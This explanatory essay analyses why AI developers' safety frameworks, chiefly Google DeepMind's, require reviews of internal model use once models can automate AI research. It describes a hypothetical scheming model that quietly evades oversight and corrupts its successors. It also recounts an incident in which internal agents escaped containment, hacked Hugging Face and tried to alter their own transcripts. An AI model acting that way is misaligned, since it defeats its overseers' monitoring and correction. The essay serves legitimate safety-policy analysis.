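# Why Safety Frameworks Attach Internal-Use Duties to AI Research Capability

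## What is an internal-use duty, and what can trigger it?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the developer will apply once a model has them. Most of those safeguards concern releasing the model to outsiders. An internal-use duty applies while the developer's own staff and computer systems use the model, even if no customer ever does. It may require a review before engineers use the model for a given purpose, or require someone to monitor what the model does during that use.

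Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve had written one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

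The company still chooses most of the content and can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in under five months. "Duty" therefore slightly overstates the commitment, which in most cases is a public promise that the developer can amend.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a framework requires new safeguards or reviews. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which are plausible paths from a model to a catastrophe. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum ability a model would need for each path to work. Google uses that minimum as the threshold and calls it a Critical Capability Level.

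Google's biology threshold concerns people with low to medium resources who want a weapon but lack the means to make one. A model reaches the threshold when, in a set of reference scenarios, its help to such people adds expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

The company then runs evaluations to test whether a model is near that level. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time, because a quick test of the bare model may understate what a determined user could get from it. Google also sets an "alert threshold" a little below the real one, since a model might otherwise cross the real threshold between two rounds of full testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company works out how close it is to the real one and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of the safeguards that the framework pairs with the real threshold,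 though Google may also decide that the model is still far off and move the alert threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for each area it covers. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical capability opens a route with no ready precedent. In the passages that METR reproduces, the framework calls for safeguards before deployment and security controls during development when a capability is High. When a capability is Critical, it calls for safeguards against the harm itself during development, whatever the company plans to release.

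The three most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six cover research automation. Research-automation capability is a model's ability to speed up or take over AI research and development, including work on its successors.

### What counts as internal deployment

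Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the developer releases it. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) might write the code that trains the next model, run experiments overnight and summarise the results, or search the developer's network for security holes.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define the term more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This covers the case that worries them most, a powerful model that outsiders do not know about. It excludes any model that customers can already buy, even if the company uses that model internally for different work and under different restrictions. Stix and colleagues point out that the internal version of a system may have different safeguards and permissions from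 the one on sale, and that the company may reserve it for its most valuable work. Anthropic likewise describes internal tools as less restricted than its products.

Outsiders have seen little of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Such tests can measure what a model can do, but they can't show which servers it is allowed to reach when the company uses it internally, or who reads its logs.

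Google's framework has a separate category, "high-risk internal deployment," for cases where employees are given the model for a purpose that could enable a severe threat. Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. Using the model to tidy up meeting notes would presumably fall outside the category.

Internal deployment also differs from development, which is the process of training and testing the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates the two, with one set of safeguards for research, another for internal deployment and another for external deployment. In practice the boundary is blurry. Much current training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. During those attempts the model may run code and use tools much as it would once deployed. How much a rule covers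 if it applies to "use" but exempts "further development" therefore depends a good deal on where the company draws the line.

### Misuse, misalignment and the safeguards against them

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model's abilities to cause harm. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Suppose an AI agent plants a hidden flaw in software. This is misuse if a criminal told it to, and misalignment if the user asked for sound code and the agent planted the flaw to pursue a goal it picked up in training. The damage could be identical, but the remedies differ. For example, checking users' identities helps against the criminal but not against the misaligned agent.

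Google defines misuse in terms of threat actors who exploit "deployed or exfiltrated models". An exfiltrated model is a stolen one, so on this definition a malicious person gets access to a dangerous ability either because the model was released or because it was stolen. Frameworks have a class of safeguard for each route.

Safeguards on release limit the public's access to the ability. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, look for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around the refusals), verify users' identities, and close the accounts of those who abuse the model.

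Weight security guards against theft. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make it work. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and strip out its trained refusals. This protection matters whether or not the company releases anything, so a biological or cyber threshold that triggers it does require precautions inside the company. But those precautions are physical and digital security measures, and they don't limit what employees may do with the model or what it may do while working for them.

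Internal-use duties address that remaining question. The measures Google lists for models with advanced research abilities include limiting what the model can access, monitoring its activity, escalating suspicious behaviour to people, and auditing. Monitoring depends on what the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls "monitorability", which is how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other traces whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are not yet well understood.

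An employee, contractor or executive may also use the model to cause harm. This insider misuse does not fit neatly under these safeguards, because an insider needs neither a public release nor a stolen copy.

### Safety cases

To judge whether safeguards are good enough at the most serious thresholds, Google asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, open to review, that a given use of a model is acceptably safe. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. An evaluation result, such as how often a model completed a set of hacking tasks, is one piece of evidence. A safety case has to explain how that evidence supports a conclusion about risk, so that a reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers.

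The factors in the argument depend on the danger. For misuse, Google would consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to deploy the model, whether other public models already offer the same help, and how often people have tried to abuse such models before. For research automation and misalignment, it would compare the safeguards with the model's abilities and consider the model's propensities (what it tends to do).

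Anthropic describes how such an argument might change as models improve. At first, the argument can be fairly simple: the model is too weak to carry out serious sabotage without someone noticing. Once that is no longer credible, the developer has to show either that it restricts and monitors the model or that the model has no tendency to deceive. Both are harder to prove, particularly if the model can recognise a test.

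In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

### Kinds of duty and kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that brings a duty into force. The familiar kind is a capability threshold, but developers also use others. Anthropic's policy has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry in it depends on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access the system has to sensitive assets. Lawmakers have used the amount of computing power as a trigger. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, depends on legal thresholds of that sort, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

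Duties vary just as much. Besides reviews and monitoring, a developer may have to publish a report or stop work. OpenAI stopped some work in the summer of 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Review before use | A governance body at Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before certain high-risk internal deployments |
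| Duty | Monitoring | OpenAI runs automated detectors on its most capable models when they use tools in training and evaluations |
| Duty | Published report | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its staff use |
| Duty | Halt to development | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks |
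| Trigger | Capability | The model can do the work of a team of AI researchers |
| Trigger | Kind of use | The developer runs the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research |
| Trigger | Access | The model can reach sensitive assets, such as the systems that train its successor |
| Trigger | Computing power | Training consumed more computation than a legal limit |

The choice of trigger matters because each has a different weakness. Computing power is easy to count, and a developer knows it early, but it is a crude guide to what a model can do. Capability is more directly related to the danger but much harder to measure. A trigger based on use or access doesn't depend on how capable the model is on paper, but it does depend on the company knowing, and honestly recording, what its staff have connected the model to.

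### One model, three thresholds

The same model can cross several thresholds at once. For example, a Google model might be able to coach a novice through making a biological weapon, mount serious cyberattacks and automate the work of AI researchers, and Google's employees might get access to it months before the public does. Which of these abilities would require Google to review how its employees use the model?

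Under Google's rules, research ability triggers the internal-use duty. The biological and cyber thresholds require deployment safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development", while the research thresholds also require them for high-risk internal deployment. Weight security applies in all three cases. If a model reaches the biological and cyber thresholds but not the research ones, those two thresholds don't require a review before staff use it, even on the company's own security systems.

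This seems backwards at first, because helping to build a weapon seems more obviously dangerous than helping with machine-learning experiments. Google explains the difference in a single footnote, attributing it to "which deployment could lead to severe harm" in each category.

The pattern has exceptions, some of them in the same documents. Google also assesses internal use when a model becomes good enough at stealth and at understanding its own situation, a lower threshold than its research thresholds. Anthropic's entry on reliance and access can apply to a model that is far from able to replace a research team. OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026 because of hacking ability. Once it judged that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran that model with tools, inside the company and before release.

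## Why would research ability be dangerous before a model is released?

Google's footnote gives the conclusion of an argument and leaves out most of the steps. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. A biological or cyber threshold usually describes help to an attacker outside the company, who can't use the model without access to it.
2. A research threshold describes work whose natural place is inside the developer, because the chips, code and training data are there.
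3. Safeguards on release limit only what outsiders can get from a model.

If all three hold, release safeguards deal with most of the danger from a model that could help someone make a weapon, but they miss most of the danger from one that could do AI research.

The thresholds fit the first premise fairly well. OpenAI sets its High level for biology at meaningful help to "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. Google judges that the people who would gain most from such help probably couldn't steal a well-guarded model, so in practice they would have to wait for a release. One exception is in OpenAI's Critical level for biology, which includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. That danger doesn't depend on release, and OpenAI would halt development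 until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI and Google define their research thresholds in terms of their own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In the September 2025 version of Google's framework, a model reached the upper level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google added that it did not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than Google does.

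Outsiders could also pose a danger. Someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could use it to build a stronger one, and Google recommended tighter security against theft for its research levels than for its biology or cyber levels. The conclusion therefore applies to "most" of the danger, not all of it.

None of this shows that research inside a company could cause severe harm. A model doesn't hurt anyone just by speeding up experiments. Google said in 2025 that research ability might "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which would be an indirect harm. There are four main accounts of how this could happen.

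### A misaligned model helps to build its successor

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, described a hypothetical case. A developer gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so the developer gives it more computing power and freedom. The model then runs into obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews or staff who want to change its objective. Whenever it quietly gets round an obstacle, the work goes faster, and the training process rewards that speed. After enough repetitions, the model habitually evades oversight, including on tasks where nobody would expect it. Stix and colleagues call this scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

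A scheming model could do damage in many jobs, but in AI research it helps build the next model. It may write the training code, choose the data or run the safety tests, and a flaw it introduces at any of these points could carry over into a successor with more ability and more responsibility. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single misaligned system deliberately corrupts all its successors. A company can withdraw a misaligned research agent just as it can a customer-service agent, but it would still be left with whatever the research agent had already built.

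People may also become worse at catching the problem. Researchers who do less of the work lose chances to notice faults and the expertise to recognise them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Companies plan to hand over safety research too. Google DeepMind researchers have written that AI may come to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. A model might then design the tests for its own successor.

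Nobody has reported a model corrupting its successor. The closest evidence is a containment failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its internal agents were working on hacking evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are among the records people would use to check on them. However, the agents were not doing AI research at the time, which matters for the argument about thresholds.

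### Progress outruns oversight

Research ability can also bring forward every other dangerous ability. If AI speeds up AI development, a model that can help with biological weapons arrives sooner, and so do the models that come after it.

Stix and colleagues give a worked example. They assume that better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a threefold improvement. A company then uses a powerful model internally and gets a ninefold improvement each year. At that pace it takes six months to make a year's worth of ordinary progress, since half a year of ninefold growth is a factor of three. (They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but measured in time it is a doubling. A true tripling would mean 27-fold growth a year, and a year's progress every four months.)

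Speed matters even if the same abilities would arrive eventually, because protections don't all speed up along with the threats. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might help people design both much faster, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. In hacking, which is almost entirely digital, defenders might keep up. Ord adds other slow processes, including safety research, deliberation within the company and the public's understanding of what is going on. AI could speed up some safety research too, so the balance won't necessarily worsen, but most of these processes involve people meeting and deciding things.

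Faster progress also gives the developer less time to test its own models. Stix and colleagues expect a company to replace its research model as soon as it has a better one, which leaves little time to test the replacement. Google's alert thresholds work only if a model doesn't improve too much between two rounds of tests. If progress doubles in speed, Google has to test twice as often or set the alert twice as far below the capability it warns of. OpenAI says it has a Critical level for self-improvement because new risks could then appear faster than its current oversight practices could identify them. One way to reach that level is for AI to produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

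### A lead that outsiders cannot see

People notice when a company builds a data centre, but Stix and colleagues argue that an acceleration driven by better software might leave no such trace, because the company would be getting more out of chips it already had. The company might also keep its most capable model internal for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

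Faster progress makes a lead of that length more valuable. With threefold improvement each year, a company six months ahead has algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's, and with ninefold improvement they are three times as efficient. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Stix and colleagues imagine such a lead giving a company, or a handful of its executives, abilities in persuasion, intelligence analysis and cyberattack that rival a state's, without a state's constitutional limits. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign governments can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A government might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that feared this might strike first.

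This is the most speculative of the four accounts. It requires a large acceleration, a secret that holds, and people willing to use their lead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman research might also translate slowly into power, since experiments and supply chains take time. The part about visibility is much less speculative. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage and outside research that a public release does. They describe internal use as upstream of release, since what a company does with its best model today determines which products exist later, and how soon.

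### The work is too valuable to hold back

Google's 2025 framework also mentions that models able to speed up AI research may give the company a reason to deploy them more widely, at higher risk.

A rough calculation by Chan and colleagues shows how strong that incentive could be. They estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ researchers in the thousands, so even the low end is hundreds of times larger than any company's research staff. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would cost no more to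 run than current models do, which may be too optimistic.

To get that labour, a company has to let the models act on their own. An agent that can read the whole codebase, start training runs and merge its own changes is far more useful than one that must ask each time. Stix and colleagues note that every such permission makes the agent harder to oversee. They add that safeguards often reduce a model's abilities, which creates pressure to weaken the safeguards for internal use. Kwon and Casper report that companies already use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, because they are more useful for research.

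Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The wider access that comes with this delegation makes sabotage easier to carry out and gives a company more to lose by slowing down when something looks wrong, though it is not a harm in itself.

### When does acceleration feed itself?

The harm that could result in the second and third accounts depends on whether the acceleration continues. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, introduced the idea in 1965. He thought that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The economists who now model the question don't think an explosion is certain,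 because good ideas get harder to find.

As AI improves, the company in effect has more researchers, but as the easy discoveries run out, each further improvement takes more research. The balance between these two effects is measured by r, the returns to research effort. If a company doubles the total research it has ever done, r is the number of times its software doubles in quality. When r is above 1, each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of quality, so the improved AI can do more than enough research for the next round. When r is below 1, each round yields less than the next one needs, and progress slows.

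Chan and colleagues write the relationship as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, for example how much work a model does per unit of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra labour speeds things up. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find.

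Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a model needs half the computing power, twice as many copies can run, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives a percentage growth rate for A that is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β. The ratio r is λ divided by β.

The table applies this to nine doublings, after which the software is 512 times as good as at the start. In each row, β is 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use. The top row uses their average of estimates from three areas of AI research, and the bottom row uses an estimate from computer chess.

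| Value of r | Each doubling, compared with the last | The ninth doubling takes | All nine take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (more than one doubling) | 24% shorter | about 16 days | 17 months |
| 1 (exactly one doubling) | the same | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.83 (less than one doubling) | 13% longer | nearly 12 months | 68 months |

In the top row, progress is more than ten times as fast after a year and a half, so progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks. In the bottom row, the software still improves enormously, but not enough to count as an explosion.

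The result is sensitive to λ. The top row has a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Most models of this kind assume that λ can't exceed 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before, and all nine doublings take about 21 months.

The estimates of r are also uncertain. The three estimates behind the average have central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but the plausible ranges for two of them extend below 1. They come from years when companies were adding computing power very fast, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues think this pushes the estimates up, while other omissions, such as improvements made after the main training run, push them down.

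A deeper problem with using a single number is that it treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, so enough weak ones could always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that by this logic some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all), and shows that an explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, human researchers remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

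In Tadepalli's central estimates, capability is well above the threshold, at 3.45, and efficiency is just above it, at 1.07. Each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum needed is 2 times. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are too noisy to support one. The evidence doesn't seem to settle the question.

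### Computing power as a bottleneck

The argument so far leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. A company with 20 million artificial researchers would have no more chips for experiments than before.

Whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard measure from economics, the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully, and an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing because they are all waiting for chips, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. In that case human researchers could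 have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In the case in between, an elasticity of exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share in producing research. With the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 from the table's top row, an explosion requires a labour share above about 72%. If labour and computing power matter equally, λ is effectively 0.70, and each doubling takes 24% longer than the last instead of 24% less time.

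Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing power each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their first estimate was 2.58, so thinking could replace chips quite easily. Their second estimate allowed for realistic experiments needing more computing power on larger models, and it was about zero, so thinking could hardly replace chips at all. More efficient algorithms don't help in the second case, because they reduce the computing power an experiment needs but also make the best models larger in the same proportion.

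The same study therefore supports both answers, and its data can't decide between them. It has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better figures, the study assumes that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, and it acknowledges that this could make the second result badly wrong. Settling the matter would require knowing whether small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, which is information the companies hold.

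### The case for a modest acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list several things besides computing power that could hold AI progress back. They estimate that progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Under their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the gains that engineers report, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the figure has been rising, so it is a weaker guide to next year than to the present.

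A real acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that step's use to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if AI cut it to zero, the total would stay at 50 until somebody improved the other step. Some steps also have a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that level off in this way, with AI helping most where results are quick to check.

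Ord objects that each generation of models takes time to design, train and put to work, however clever the models are, and the longest training runs take three months or more. He proves that capability can't grow towards infinity in a finite time, as some of the economic models predict, unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and each new model might be a much bigger jump than the last. But a company that needs three months per generation would get at least a few chances a year to stop and examine what it has built.

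If AI speeds up research only modestly, the argument for internal-use duties is weaker, but much of it still holds. The worst version of the hidden lead probably requires an intelligence explosion. Oversight could suffer without one, since even a one-off doubling of speed would halve the time available for testing. A misaligned model could also sabotage its successor's training, even in a company where progress was slowing down.

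Another finding by Cunningham and colleagues fits less well with the claim that every dangerous ability would arrive sooner. They distinguish narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad ability, which helps with everything else. The feedback loop needs only narrow ability. AI could therefore improve quickly at making training cheaper but only slowly at other things, such as biology, where progress may depend on data from real laboratories. In that case, a research threshold would give less warning about biological weapons than Google and OpenAI assume.

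### Research skill, or just access?

The argument for a research threshold also assumes that the danger of internal use comes from research skill, which is true in only some of the accounts.

The acceleration clearly depends on research skill, and so does any lead that comes from it. A company can't speed up its research with a model that is bad at research. (It could still gain a smaller lead simply by keeping a strong model to itself.)

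Sabotage depends mostly on access and trust. A model that can edit the code that scores safety tests can spoil the tests without being a brilliant researcher. Skill helps it avoid getting caught, and it probably takes a lot of skill to create a flaw subtle enough to pass expert review. But an agent doesn't need to be subtle if nobody reviews its work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got as far as they did through hacking ability and weak containment.

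Uses other than research also create commercial pressure to give models access. Kwon and Casper mention models that analyse detailed data on users' behaviour, or that plan business strategy from confidential information. Both uses are valuable and involve broad access, and a model could be trusted with either while still poor at AI research.

The best argument for the research threshold is that companies tend to give models more access as they become more skilled. A company has little reason to let a model run its training pipeline until the model is good at research, and then it has a strong reason to. If so, research ability is a reasonable sign that a model is about to get the kind of access that makes sabotage possible. It fails as a warning when a company gives that access to a less skilled model, perhaps because the model is cheap and can run overnight.

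## How did Google DeepMind come to review internal use for research capability?

The first two versions of Google's framework, from May 2024 and February 2025, aimed their deployment safeguards at misuse. The third version, from September 2025, made a model's research ability a reason to review how Google's own staff use the model. Google changed which internal uses the review covers in April 2026.

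### Research as a misuse risk

Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biology, hacking and machine-learning research. A model reached the lower research level if it could significantly speed up work at a leading AI laboratory that used it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It reached the upper level if it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google described even these research levels as misuse risks, because malicious actors might use such a model to develop powerful AI of their own.

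The threshold therefore measured what a model could do inside a laboratory, although the danger lay outside it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found this confusing. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), he asked whether the "misuse" consisted of helping the wrong people with their research. He was content for the time being with safeguards that applied only on deployment, since a model that is safe to deploy is also safe to keep. But a much more capable model might be dangerous before anyone released or stole it, because it could communicate with researchers or reach other computers.

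Version 1.0 included internal use in its deployment safeguards, which Google sorted into four levels, from 0 to 3. Level 2 included some protection against "inappropriate internal access", such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. Level 3 included tight restrictions on internal use. Neither was specific to research, so both could also have applied to a biology model. But Google had not yet decided which safeguards went with which capability, so reaching a threshold did not trigger either measure.

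"Inappropriate internal access" also sounds like insider misuse rather than misalignment. A critic pointed this out in an online discussion soon after publication, and was more worried about a model that schemes and escapes while the company uses it to develop AI. Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, conceded the point. He explained that the deployment safeguards addressed only misuse because the whole framework did, and that the team had started with misuse because it expected deliberate misuse to appear first. Google had left misaligned AI to future versions of the framework.

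Shah also clarified that "deployment" meant external deployment unless the text said otherwise. Shah accepted that the research thresholds would require thought about internal deployment, and added that many of the others would too. Google has since written internal-deployment rules for its research thresholds, but not for its biology or hacking thresholds.

Version 2.0 brought misalignment into the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) announced an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while hiding different ones. It also announced a more consistent procedure for applying deployment safeguards. The procedure covered misuse risks, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws and policies.

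Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in a safety framework. They consider misalignment distinct from automated AI research but accept that the two overlap.

### Safety cases for large internal deployments

Google DeepMind linked research capability to internal use in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Until then, Google had reviewed safety cases before external launches. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that it would also review them before large-scale internal deployments of models at the framework's research capability levels, because such deployments "can also pose risk".

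They gave two reasons to worry about misalignment at these levels. The first is a model's "potential for undirected action", which presumably means it might do things nobody asked for. The second is that a company will probably build such a model into its processes for developing and deploying AI.

Only the second reason explains why Google singled out research. Skill at research, unlike skill at biology, gives a company a particular reason to let a model into its training pipeline. The capacity for undirected action does not explain the choice, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself also has that capacity, and Google did not extend the review to the cyber threshold.

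Google also warned in the framework itself that research ability may come with a greater ability to undermine human control. This danger and the temptation to deploy models more widely could both arise from Google's own use of a model, whereas version 1.0 had concentrated on outsiders.

Google expected a speed-up in AI development to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It gave this as a reason not to protect the weights even more strongly at the lower research level, since a thief would get the model without the workflows. This also strengthens the case for reviewing internal use, because the company has both the model and the workflows.

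Version 3.0 already contained the footnote that attributes the difference between the misuse and research rules to which deployments could lead to severe harm. The footnote doesn't name those deployments, but the rules cover external deployments for misuse, and both external and large internal deployments for research. Google kept the footnote almost word for word in 2026, even though it had by then changed which internal deployments the rules covered.

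When Google reviews an internal deployment for dangers from research ability, it considers whether outside attackers "or the model in question" could get round the safeguards, whereas for misuse it tests whether threat actors could. A test that includes the model is harder to design, because the model may know a good deal about the company's systems. Under version 3.0, a governance body at Google had to find the safety case adequate before the internal deployment could begin.

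### From "large scale" to "high-risk"

Google did not define "large scale" in version 3.0, so the phrase could have meant many employees, many copies of the model or a lot of computing power. In version 3.1, Google replaced it with "high-risk internal deployment" and added a glossary that defines the new term by what employees use the model for, such as security infrastructure or automated research.

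This widens the rule in one direction. Suppose six engineers use a model at a research threshold to rebuild the system that controls access to Google's servers. Version 3.0 would probably not have required a review, because six people are not a large-scale deployment. Version 3.1 does require one. That seems right, since a single agent with the wrong permissions could do a lot of damage.

It narrows the rule in another way. If 100,000 employees used the same model to draft memos and look up the holiday policy, the deployment would be large-scale but probably not high-risk.

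Ordinary programming is a harder case. Suppose engineers across the company use the model to write code for maps and email. No single team's use looks like a severe threat, but a misaligned model would be contributing code to an enormous amount of software. The old wording would have covered this use. The new wording covers it only if Google decides that it could enable a severe threat, and the framework doesn't specify who makes that decision.

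The new test is probably better on balance, because what a model is doing matters more than how many people are using it, but it is also easier to argue about. Google's list of updates for version 3.1 includes the new lower thresholds and tighter security but not this change, and Google gave no reason for the new wording.

The table shows when each version requires deployment safeguards to have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

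| Threshold reached | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse (such as biology or cyber) | "only for external deployment, not further development" | "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development" |
| Research | "only for external deployment and large scale internal deployment, not further development" | "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development" |

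Google also made its misuse rule more explicit. In 2025 the word "only" implied that internal use was exempt, and in 2026 Google said so directly. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting a model's risk with "for example", but Version 3.1 drops those words and states them as conditions. These changes clarified both the duty for research and the exemption for misuse.

Neither rule requires deployment safeguards for further development. Google's version 1.0 made a similar distinction, requiring security against theft before a model reached a threshold but deployment safeguards only before deployment. Version 3.1 still requires adequate security for the weights as a condition of further development.

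Suppose model A, which has reached a research threshold, writes the training code for a new model, B. A is in high-risk internal deployment and needs a review. B doesn't need one while it is in development, even if it runs code and uses tools during training. If Google later uses B in its research pipeline and has found that B reaches a research threshold, B will need a review too.

Version 3.1 was the latest that Shah and Farquhar listed in July 2026.

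### Who decides, and when

The review can only happen if Google knows that a model has reached a threshold. Google conducts a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment. It also runs its risk process on various versions of a model during development, "as appropriate", and can draw on what it knows about the speed of its own research. But it doesn't require the full assessment to be finished before staff start using the model. In principle, staff could use a model for months before Google finds out that the use needed a review.

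The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis, and asks for safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Google can choose whether to consult outside experts.

Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI, thinks a stricter promise might not help much. Speaking personally in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah opposed firm safety commitments by AI companies, mainly because researchers keep changing their minds about what works. A few years ago, for example, people in the field liked the idea of adding more writing about alignment to a model's training data so that the model could help with alignment research. Shah thinks the prevailing view is now the reverse, partly because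 such writing could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would now have to choose between its promise and its best judgement.

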